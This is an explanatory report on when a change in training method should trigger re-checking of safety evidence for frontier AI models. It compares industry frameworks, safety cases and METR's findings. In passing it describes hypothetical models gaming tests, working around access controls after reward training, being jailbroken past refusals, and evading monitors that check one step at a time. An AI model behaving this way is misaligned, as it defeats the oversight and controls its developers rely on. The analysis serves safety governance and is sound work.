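# When a change in training method should reopen the safety evidence for an AI model

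## What safety evidence depends on, and what can trigger a new look at it

Companies that build advanced AI models rely on safety evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. This evidence consists of test results, monitoring records, and the arguments that lead from these to a conclusion. Companies gather it on models trained with a particular method, and when they change the method, only some of it still holds. Re-validation means checking whether existing evidence still supports its conclusion and replacing it where it does not. A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges the developer to re-validate. Developers, researchers and regulators disagree about what the trigger should be.

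Suppose a developer tests a model on two-hour tasks and finds that it fails to complete a cyberattack, declines to help with weapons, and hands the job back to the user when an access control blocks it. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training adjusts it toward behaviour that scores well. After this training, the model works unattended for two days.

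Tests of the defences against theft of the model's files still apply, because retraining does not change those defences. The old scores are also a rough minimum, since a model that could fix a certain kind of bug most likely still can, although training on one skill sometimes weakens another. The finding about cyberattacks no longer applies. A failed test does not show whether the model gave up early or did not know how to continue, and a model that gave up early may succeed once it has learned to keep going. The result on access controls no longer applies either, because the new training rewarded finishing the job. The refusal results still apply only in part. The model will probably respond to a single request for weapons advice as it did before, but nobody has checked what it does thirty hours into a job whose steps each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon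 models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed.

The gap between two hours and two days is also wider than it sounds, because the two hours refer to a human expert's time. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI models can do unaided, defines a two-hour task as one that takes a human expert two hours. AI agents typically finish such tasks several times faster, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a model that passed may have run for well under an hour. The developer can't simply use a longer test, because METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. There are only about 230 of these tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).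 One model had already reached the 16-hour limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

### How developers make a model, and what they can change

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, developers build a model in stages that often overlap. They collect and clean data, then carry out pre-training, the first large run, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples, RL from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards, which bases them on results that can be checked, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers usually alternate between post-training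 and testing until the model meets their specification, so it matters which version a test result comes from. Next they combine the model with filters, tools, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. They then release the system, sometimes only inside the company, and keep updating it.

Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same survey, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It places the acceleration in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to RL and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The timing is consistent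 with RL having caused the speed-up but does not prove it.

A developer can change its training regime, meaning the data, the objectives and rewards, or the order of the stages. For example, a company that has rewarded answers people like might start rewarding code that passes tests. The model may then find ways of passing the tests that nobody intended, and earlier evidence about how it does tasks becomes doubtful.

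A model's architecture is its internal structure. Most leading models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input that matter most. Replacing attention with another way of carrying information forward would change the architecture. This could weaken evidence about monitoring more than other safety evidence, because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use if a new design does more of that reasoning in internal numbers rather than in text.

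Autonomy is how long and how freely a model acts without a person directing or checking it. It can change without any training, as when a developer gives a chat model a web browser, a memory and permission to work overnight as an agent. The two-day model's training regime and autonomy changed together, while its architecture stayed the same.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evidence about capability concerns what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Evidence about propensity concerns what the model tends to do, such as flattering its user or taking risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours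 one gender, so it produces poor allocations even though it can produce the best ones.

They also express the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. For capability, they use a standard model from psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. In this formula θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, one of their test questions offers $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are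 $10, $15 and $5, so a reckless system errs by choosing the third option and a timid one by choosing the first. If u goes to infinity, so that too much of the tendency does no harm, the formula becomes the capability curve.

More training usually increases capability, so a developer can show that a model falls well short of a dangerous level and treat the gap as a safety margin. Such a margin is harder to rely on when re-validating a propensity, because a propensity can be too strong or too weak, and developers can seldom predict which way new training will push it.

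Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models toward either extreme of four tendencies, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The questions were easy enough that ability did not limit the models' performance. Tendencies measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and ability and tendencies together predicted it better than either did alone. A model's tendencies can therefore change while its ability stays the same. The study is limited as evidence about training because the researchers shifted the tendencies with prompts, and because a preference for red is very different from a habit of evading monitors. Tools for measuring the more worrying tendencies are still at an early stage; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) is an attempt to measure tendencies beyond those four.

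Training can also change a model's abilities and its tendencies separately. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes what it tends to do, but may leave it able to fulfil them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) points out that users may later reach that ability with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the refusals. This is why OpenAI, for example, commits to testing capability on versions that almost never refuse. Fine-tuning a model on X-ray images should make it better at reading them, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the model more or less honest. RL on long tasks is likely to change both abilities and tendencies, because it rewards skill and persistence.

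### Safety frameworks and safety cases

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. METR counted twelve in December 2025, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer promises further assessment or stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical threshold as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A framework commits the company in advance, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

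Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough in one stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use such arguments. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them. Under a safety framework, a company might promise to test for weapons knowledge and add safeguards above a certain threshold. In a safety case, it would have to explain why staying below that threshold means that this model, trained in this way and open to these users, poses no unacceptable risk. It would also have to state its assumptions, so reviewers might be able to see when a later change in training method breaks one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics in other industries who think safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to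 write and review.

### Five kinds of trigger

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include commitments on when or how often the developer will evaluate its models. These policies, and the rules that governments have begun to write, use five kinds of trigger: compute, capability, a set schedule, a specified change, and a warning sign while the model is in use. Many policies combine several.

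A compute trigger applies when training compute passes a set amount. The developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for such a rule on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. That argument is weaker now. Through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples and far less compute than any threshold. The count also leaves out tools and longer running times. Some rules narrow the gap by using effective compute, which adjusts the figure upward for better algorithms. But if the RL that produced the two-day model used only a small fraction of the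 compute used in pre-training, a raw compute trigger would miss it.

Capability triggers are based on test scores, regardless of what caused the scores to change. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Magic, a company that builds coding models, set its threshold at 50% on a public programming benchmark. Such triggers can catch gains from RL, distillation or better scaffolding, but only if the tests leave room for scores to rise. A model retrained for two-day jobs may already have been near the top of a two-hour test. The triggers also miss changes in a model's propensities that don't affect its scores.

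A fixed schedule is the simplest trigger. Microsoft's framework requires a check at least every six months, and the South Korean internet company Naver aims for one every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Regular checks catch the slow build-up of improvements that are each too small to report. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted six months of accumulated fine-tuning as grounds for a full assessment, and the company acknowledged that it was using time because it had no metric for such gains. But a schedule doesn't take account of what the developer has changed. A company may rely on outdated evidence for months if it retrains its model the week after a review, and it has to repeat the same tests even if it has changed nothing.

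When the trigger is a named change, the developer or regulator lists in advance which changes count. OpenAI's framework mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing a model's weights and adding significant features, where these mean the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers consider significant architectural or algorithmic improvements when they choose which training runs to assess, mainly as predictors of a jump in capability. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, addresses method more directly. Under the code, a material change in how a company develops its models can be a ground for reviewing its framework. A trigger of this kind can apply on the day a developer changes its rewards, before any test score has changed. However, it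 misses changes that the developer or regulator did not foresee. Words such as "significant" and "material" also leave the developer to judge its own case, and a long series of small changes may never include one that qualifies.

The remaining trigger is a warning sign while the model is in use, such as an incident, a near miss or an odd pattern in the monitoring records. Such signs led OpenAI to pause its long-running model. They can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after the model has had the chance to do damage. The Frontier Model Forum observes that being able to reverse a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. Monitoring can also miss warning signs, because a monitor that checks one action at a time may pass every step of a plan that no reviewer would have approved as a whole.

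Developers, researchers and regulators have combined these triggers into four main approaches. The most common in company policy is to re-assess a model when its capability or compute crosses a preset threshold. Advocates of safety cases want developers to write down the assumptions behind their safety conclusions and re-assess when a change invalidates one. A more demanding proposal is to re-examine the model at every stage of training, regardless of what has changed. Laws and codes of practice require an updated assessment after a material change, so whether a given change requires one depends on how "material" is defined.

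## Re-assess when capability or compute crosses a set line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google re-assess their models mainly when capability, or a measure of progress such as effective compute, crosses a preset line. Under this approach, how a company trained its model matters only if it changes these measurements. Each company's framework adds to this basic plan.

### The case for watching capability

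A model can cause severe harm only if it has the necessary abilities. A model that does not know how to make a pathogen cannot teach a novice to make one, whatever its tendencies and however its developer trained it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and, for each, the smallest set of abilities the model would need, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. If a model falls short of every level, Google treats the risk as acceptable, because for each of these routes to harm the model lacks at least one ability it would need.

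A capability test also works for any training method, so nobody has to guess beforehand which changes in training are dangerous. If a model can break into a well-defended network, a good test of that skill should reveal it, however the model learned it.

This approach worked for OpenAI with a model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, within days of new internal tests in August 2026, the company concluded it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level might, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI reached this conclusion from test results and expert judgement while Astra was still unreleased, and did not have to work out which part of the training had produced the skill.

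Developers adjust data, rewards and training stages constantly, and most adjustments probably make no difference to severe risks. A full assessment under Anthropic's 2025 policy could take about a month, so a company that ran one after every adjustment would never catch up. To keep up with frequent releases, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests for most of them and slower, deeper studies to check that those tests are sound.

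A fixed threshold may also make a company prepare earlier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains the original hope that staff would hurry to build certain safeguards if their company's own policy held that training a model with certain abilities was unsafe without them. A promise to reassess after "important" changes in training would give them a much vaguer target.

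### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It planned a full assessment of how close its models were to the next level once effective compute had increased fourfold or three months of post-training improvements had accumulated.

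In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) adds that its most recent tests had finished three days late, and that the delay had let teams improve how they drew out the model's abilities. Some tests had still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Without these, a model can look weaker than it is. Anthropic thought the risk was small, but its experience is a reason for caution about more frequent triggers of any kind, because a rushed assessment can produce worse evidence than the one it replaces.

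Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) details the fourfold rule. Anthropic would first run a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. If it was not, no further testing was necessary. Anthropic defined effective compute by performance, so a model has K times the effective compute of an earlier one if it does as well on relevant tasks as the earlier one would have done with K times the training compute.

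Suppose Anthropic doubles the computation in a training run and also finds algorithms that achieve twice as much with each unit of computation. Effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, so a full assessment is due even though raw computation has only doubled. With 1.5 times the computation and the same better algorithms, the factor is 3 and the rule does not require one.

Algorithmic efficiency can't be measured directly, so a developer has to estimate gains in effective compute from test scores. If each doubling of compute under the old training recipe adds 5 points on a set of coding and science tests, a new model that scores s points higher has gained a factor of K = 2^(s/5) in effective compute. A gain of 10 points gives K = 4. The calculation is the same whether the points came from more chips or better ideas. Small gains accumulate because each new model is compared with the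 last fully assessed one. After three successive models, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the total gain is 1.6³ ≈ 4.1, and the third model needs a full assessment.

The rule worked less well for post-training. Anthropic's definition referred to a pre-trained model, and the company planned to track effective compute during pre-training. Improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding fell under the six-month limit instead. The RL that turned a two-hour model into a two-day model would have counted the same as any other improvement. If Anthropic had done that RL in the second month, it could have waited another four months before a full assessment. The quick check might have picked up a jump in scores sooner, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could order an assessment at any time. But a change in training method did not by itself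 require the company to re-assess the model.

The interval between assessments also depended on an assumption about training. The 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should stay below a dangerous level even with six times its effective compute. With the next assessment at four times, this left a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because its methods could not predict one with confidence, and its tests in one area had not been designed to establish one. It relied on rough forecasts instead, which it considered acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Pre-training had given the company some reason to expect smooth improvement, but a new kind of RL might raise an ability more abruptly, and a forecast based on the old method could then fail before the next assessment.

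### Reports every three to six months

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold rule. Under version 3, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Each report must cover the models' behaviour as well as their capabilities, and explain how both affect the overall level of risk. This partly addresses changes in training method. A new reward scheme that made a model more deceptive without making it more capable would now be reviewed, though possibly months later.

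Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not put a number on "significantly". For an internal model, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

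Because the internal rule refers to risk, a change in training that affected only a model's tendencies could trigger it. The same change in a public model would not trigger an early analysis, because the rule for public models refers only to capability. A new public model would still be examined, since Anthropic also publishes system cards, which report test results for particular models. An update to an existing public model could more easily go unexamined.

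Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, also requires Risk Reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This trigger depends on how much autonomy the company gives the model, but it is narrow. A model that worked unattended for two days on a customer's accounts would not need an earlier analysis for that reason alone.

What the policy requires also depends on Anthropic's judgement of a model. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report from that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of staff who used its models,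 but METR thought the sample, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about risk. So even with a numerical threshold, a developer may still have to make a judgement that outsiders dispute.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Version 3.4 also sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The second condition applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automated research could plausibly account for much of the doubling. The normal rate is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the pace it would otherwise have expected, whichever is higher.

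Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not by 18. Effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months at the normal pace (ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 of a year) and in less than four months at double speed. Under the 2025 policy, the six-month limit would therefore have applied first at the normal pace, and the fourfold rule would have applied first at double speed.

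METR examined Anthropic's pace of development in the autumn of 2026, with about eleven weeks of access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute. A trigger based on raw compute would therefore have required new assessments no more often than before, even though capabilities were advancing nearly twice as fast.

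METR described three unreleased models whose training Anthropic completed between July and October 2026. Up to six months can pass between Risk Reports, so a company working at this speed can train several models before the next one is due. If none of them prompts an early analysis, the public learns about them only in the next report, or not at all if Anthropic decides they fall outside the report's scope.

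Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the results showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. That uncertainty matters because the threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size.

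In an amended filing for its planned share sale in November 2026, Anthropic judged its position by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than by what it had observed in current ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company said it might soon reach the threshold, had not found any current model to be over the line, and was still evaluating the data. According to the article, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations immediately. Because the policy's wording is "observe or expect", a forecast can be enough to cross the threshold, which helps when the aim is to prepare for a danger before it arrives.

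If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a fuller version. Yet the threshold measures only how fast capabilities are rising and how much of the research is done by AI. Automated researchers might change the training method ten times in a month, and Anthropic could not use the threshold to determine which of its older test results still held.

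The three companies also set this line in different places. OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement includes AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. A twofold acceleration would cross Anthropic's line but fall far short of OpenAI's. Google refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

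### What OpenAI's framework counts as a change

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks.

OpenAI's framework covers, among other cases, every frontier model that the company plans to release, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3. This is the best protection the framework offers against a change in training method, because a company usually adopts a very different method in a new model, and OpenAI would test that model anyway.

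Another example is any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI staff use. This example does not cover an agent that gains permissions and running time without a substantial gain in capability.

A change in training method might come under OpenAI's next rule, which covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as a release of its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), when those changes leave the existing reports out of date. This is close to re-validation, since OpenAI has to ask whether its old evidence still fits the new situation. But all the changes OpenAI mentions come after it has finished its own training. A new reward scheme could make an old report just as inapplicable, and OpenAI does not mention one.

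The last example covers incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In a footnote, OpenAI says that if it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has already placed below its "High" threshold, the result will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run, is unlikely to create a dangerous new skill. Fine-tuning is more of a concern because it can mean brief training on X-ray images or much longer training that changes how the model works, and the footnote doesn't distinguish between them.

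This part of the rule is also somewhat circular. OpenAI needs a reason to think capability has jumped before it examines the model more closely, but it may find that reason only by testing. Automated tests would reduce the problem if the company ran them on every update. The framework requires them for every model it covers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would run them on an update it has judged to fall outside the framework.

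The four items are examples, and the general rule also covers a change in training that might push a model over a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, decides doubtful cases. OpenAI writes in the introduction that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It took this as a reason to test faster and more often, but did not make a change of method a trigger in its own right.

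The framework lists long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful steps without human direction, as a subject for research, but does not give it a threshold of its own. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches a High or Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. The two-day model would need that report if it also reached one of those levels in cybersecurity, but working independently for two days would not be enough to require it.

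OpenAI came closer to naming training in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, a report could need updating if, for example, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and may skip an update if capabilities have not materially changed. Since August 2026, the company has also had rules for checking models during training.

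### Google's check after post-training

Google rechecks models more readily. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Google also runs a lighter check on various saved versions of a model after a further round of post-training. Staff consider each version's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may add shortened versions of the tests for dangerous abilities.

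The light check avoids much of the circularity in OpenAI's rule, because the end of a training run triggers it, whether or not anyone suspects a jump in capability. But Google does another full assessment only if capability has risen materially and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Suppose Google trains a model on long tasks and its benchmark scores rise sharply. The check would reveal the rise, and Google would ask whether the model was now close enough to a dangerous level to need a full assessment. If instead the scores stayed the same but the model started to work around access controls because the new rewards favoured finishing the job, the check might find no material increase in capability, so the rule would not require a full assessment. Staff could still decide that the new training justified a closer look, since they do consider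 where a version came from, but the framework treats that origin as a clue to the model's capability.

Google counts different versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version that has gone through months of new RL may therefore still count as the old model, in which case it does not automatically get the full assessment that a new model would. As developers make more of their gains in post-training, larger changes can count as updates under this definition.

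One part of the framework does address tendencies directly. Google has a separate threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can no longer rule out the possibility of them significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches this threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, considering the model's tendencies and high-risk uses inside the company, though it does not commit to an interval. These assessments could uncover the effects of a new training method even if the model had gained no new abilities.

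### Models already over the line

Capability triggers make most sense for models that are too weak to cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had given it confidence in their safety, even without safeguards. It expected this to change soon, and by August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability.

Once a model can cause severe harm, the developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer has to show instead that the safeguards work and that the model does not tend to misuse its abilities. A further rise in capability may weaken that argument, and a change in training can too, even if capability scores stay the same.

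OpenAI says it might show that a capable model is well aligned by citing user reports and monitoring from earlier deployments that revealed no significant unexpected failures. It also expects to reuse many safeguards, so that most deployments need few new ones and little new testing. Reuse is sensible when the next model resembles the last. But if OpenAI has since begun to reward long, independent work in training, a good record from models that answered short questions is much weaker evidence, and a capability score does not measure that change. OpenAI promises to review safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, but the model may already be in use by then.

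Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar gap. After the company approved the safeguards for a model over a threshold, it had to revisit them at least once a year, however often it retrained the model. Its newer Risk Reports shorten that interval. Google requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level and may revise it based on monitoring or incidents after release. A change in training method alone is not enough to trigger a full re-assessment under any of the three.

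The table compares the triggers in the main frameworks. It leaves out OpenAI's separate legal framework.

| Trigger | Anthropic, 2025 (version 2.2) | Anthropic, 2026 (version 3.4) | OpenAI, 2025 (version 2) | Google, 2026 (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by performance | None | None | None; size is one factor in the light check |
| Capability | Same fourfold rule | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Material increase that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |
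| Schedule | Six months of post-training improvements | Report every three to six months | No fixed interval for re-testing models | Periodic misalignment reviews for models past the stealth threshold |
| Use or autonomy | Better scaffolding counts toward the six months | Internal use for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Fine-tuning access, release of weights, major features; agents that advance the frontier | High-risk internal use of models past certain thresholds |
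| Training method | None | None, though faster progress through automated research has its own threshold | None | End of a post-training run prompts a light check |
| Warning signs in use | Monitoring of safeguards, reviewed regularly | No separate trigger | Evidence that safeguards are failing | Monitoring or incidents may lead to a revised assessment |

Even so, these frameworks are more specific than some. A quarter of the company policies in METR's comparison make no commitment about when or how often to evaluate models.

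## Write down the assumptions and re-assess when a change breaks one

Capability thresholds can miss a change in training that leaves test scores unchanged. A safety case can catch it if the developer has written down what its argument assumes about training. If the developer later changes the training method, reviewers can look up which assumptions no longer hold and which claims relied on them.

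### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The developer breaks it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing them until each is narrow enough to test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common notation that separates claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an established fact, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a model fails every exercise in a set of hacking tests. This result supports the claim "the model could not break into a bank" only if the exercises are no harder than a real break-in and the model performed as well as it could.

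The case also needs a context, which for Buhl and colleagues includes a detailed description of the system (its architecture, training process and safeguards) and of the setting in which people will use it. The developer lists the changes the case already allows for, the changes that call for an updated case, and any time limits and assumptions. The case must also define "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues' sample case treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million a year. The UK government's AI security institute, AISI, defines a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context, so a developer could write one for a training run as well as for a release.

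A defeater is a reason to doubt one step of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency protocol. If there is evidence that staff might not follow the protocol in a real emergency, the test no longer shows much. Until someone resolves the doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, including the argument's main conclusion. These claims may still be true and the system may be safe, but the developer can't currently show it. A new training method can be a defeater for every step that relied on the old one.

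According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough, and safety cases then spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport. Aerospace, defence and self-driving cars adopted them later.

### Revising a case after release

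In a discussion of robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure. If someone retrains a model or replaces a sensor, the old tests no longer describe the machine in use. Buhl and colleagues want developers to start writing a safety case while they design the system, when it can still influence the training, and to keep updating it after release. For example, if a case relies on a model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share once the public is using the model. They suggest revising the case at regular intervals, after events such as a new jailbreak, or both.

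Their sample case allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training that uses about 10% of the pre-training compute. Beyond those limits, the developer has to prepare a new case. This is only a sketch, but it shows how an assumption can become a trigger, and the choice of assumption matters. A compute trigger like this one could miss the RL that taught a model to work for two days, which an assumption about the length of the training tasks would have caught.

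Buhl and colleagues left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment, and suggested looking to software and self-driving cars for lessons. More than a year later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, still found no consensus on what should trigger re-certification. It recommends that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and give clear criteria for what counts as a material change. Such a change would automatically drop the certificate to a lower level.

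### Safety cases that software can check

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system for keeping safety cases current in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The system combines two tools from the self-driving car industry. The first is checkable safety arguments, which are structured so that software can test them for consistency. The second is safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case.

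The developer enters the case into the system and links its parts to the material they depend on, such as test reports and descriptions of the model. The developer then sets indicators for the claims, each with a threshold. If one claim is that a monitor will detect harmful actions, its indicator might be the share of staged harmful actions that the monitor catches, with a minimum of 95%. When someone changes a linked item, the software flags any part of the argument that no longer agrees with it. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software flags the claim. People then decide whether to gather new evidence, rewrite the argument or restrict the model, and they pass the revised case to whoever is responsible for the deployment. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for a case about hacking ability, but they did not try to establish whether the original argument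 was correct.

A consistency check can flag a change in training method on the day it happens, but only if the developer has linked the safety case to a description of the method. Suppose the claim that a model respects access controls is linked to a file that specifies the model's rewards. If someone edited that file, the check would flag the claim before the new model was trained. If the safety case referred only to the model's name and test scores, the check would miss the edit.

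An indicator usually gives a later warning. A count of how often the model bypasses access controls, for example, can't cross its threshold until the model has bypassed them several times and someone has noticed. But developers can choose indicators that give earlier warning. Comparing customers' jobs with the longest test would show when the jobs had become longer than anything tested, possibly before any harm occurred.

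Lee and colleagues build on this work with a pattern for systems that change continually. Its top claim is that the system is still acceptably safe after a given update. To support this claim, the developer shows that staff followed a controlled update process, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators have stayed within preset bounds. The comparison between versions is the weak point when the training method changes, because two versions might score the same on two-hour tests even though the company has retrained one of them for two-day jobs. A small test can also miss a real difference.

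Lee and colleagues tested one of their other patterns on 200 synthetic government tenders. The existing pairs of human reviewers had an inconsistency rate of 3.0%, and pairs of one human and one AI model had a rate of 2.8%. The trial did not involve an update, so it provides no evidence about the pattern for updates.

Engineers working on other autonomous systems have automated more of this re-assessment. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a method in which they mark in advance which parts of an assurance case to reopen after a software update or a persistent alert, and estimate how much effort it will take to redo each one. Software reruns the checks that take little effort, and people handle the rest. Many of those checks need a mathematical model of the system, which nobody has for a large language model, so mainly the record-keeping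 carries over.

### A register of evidence

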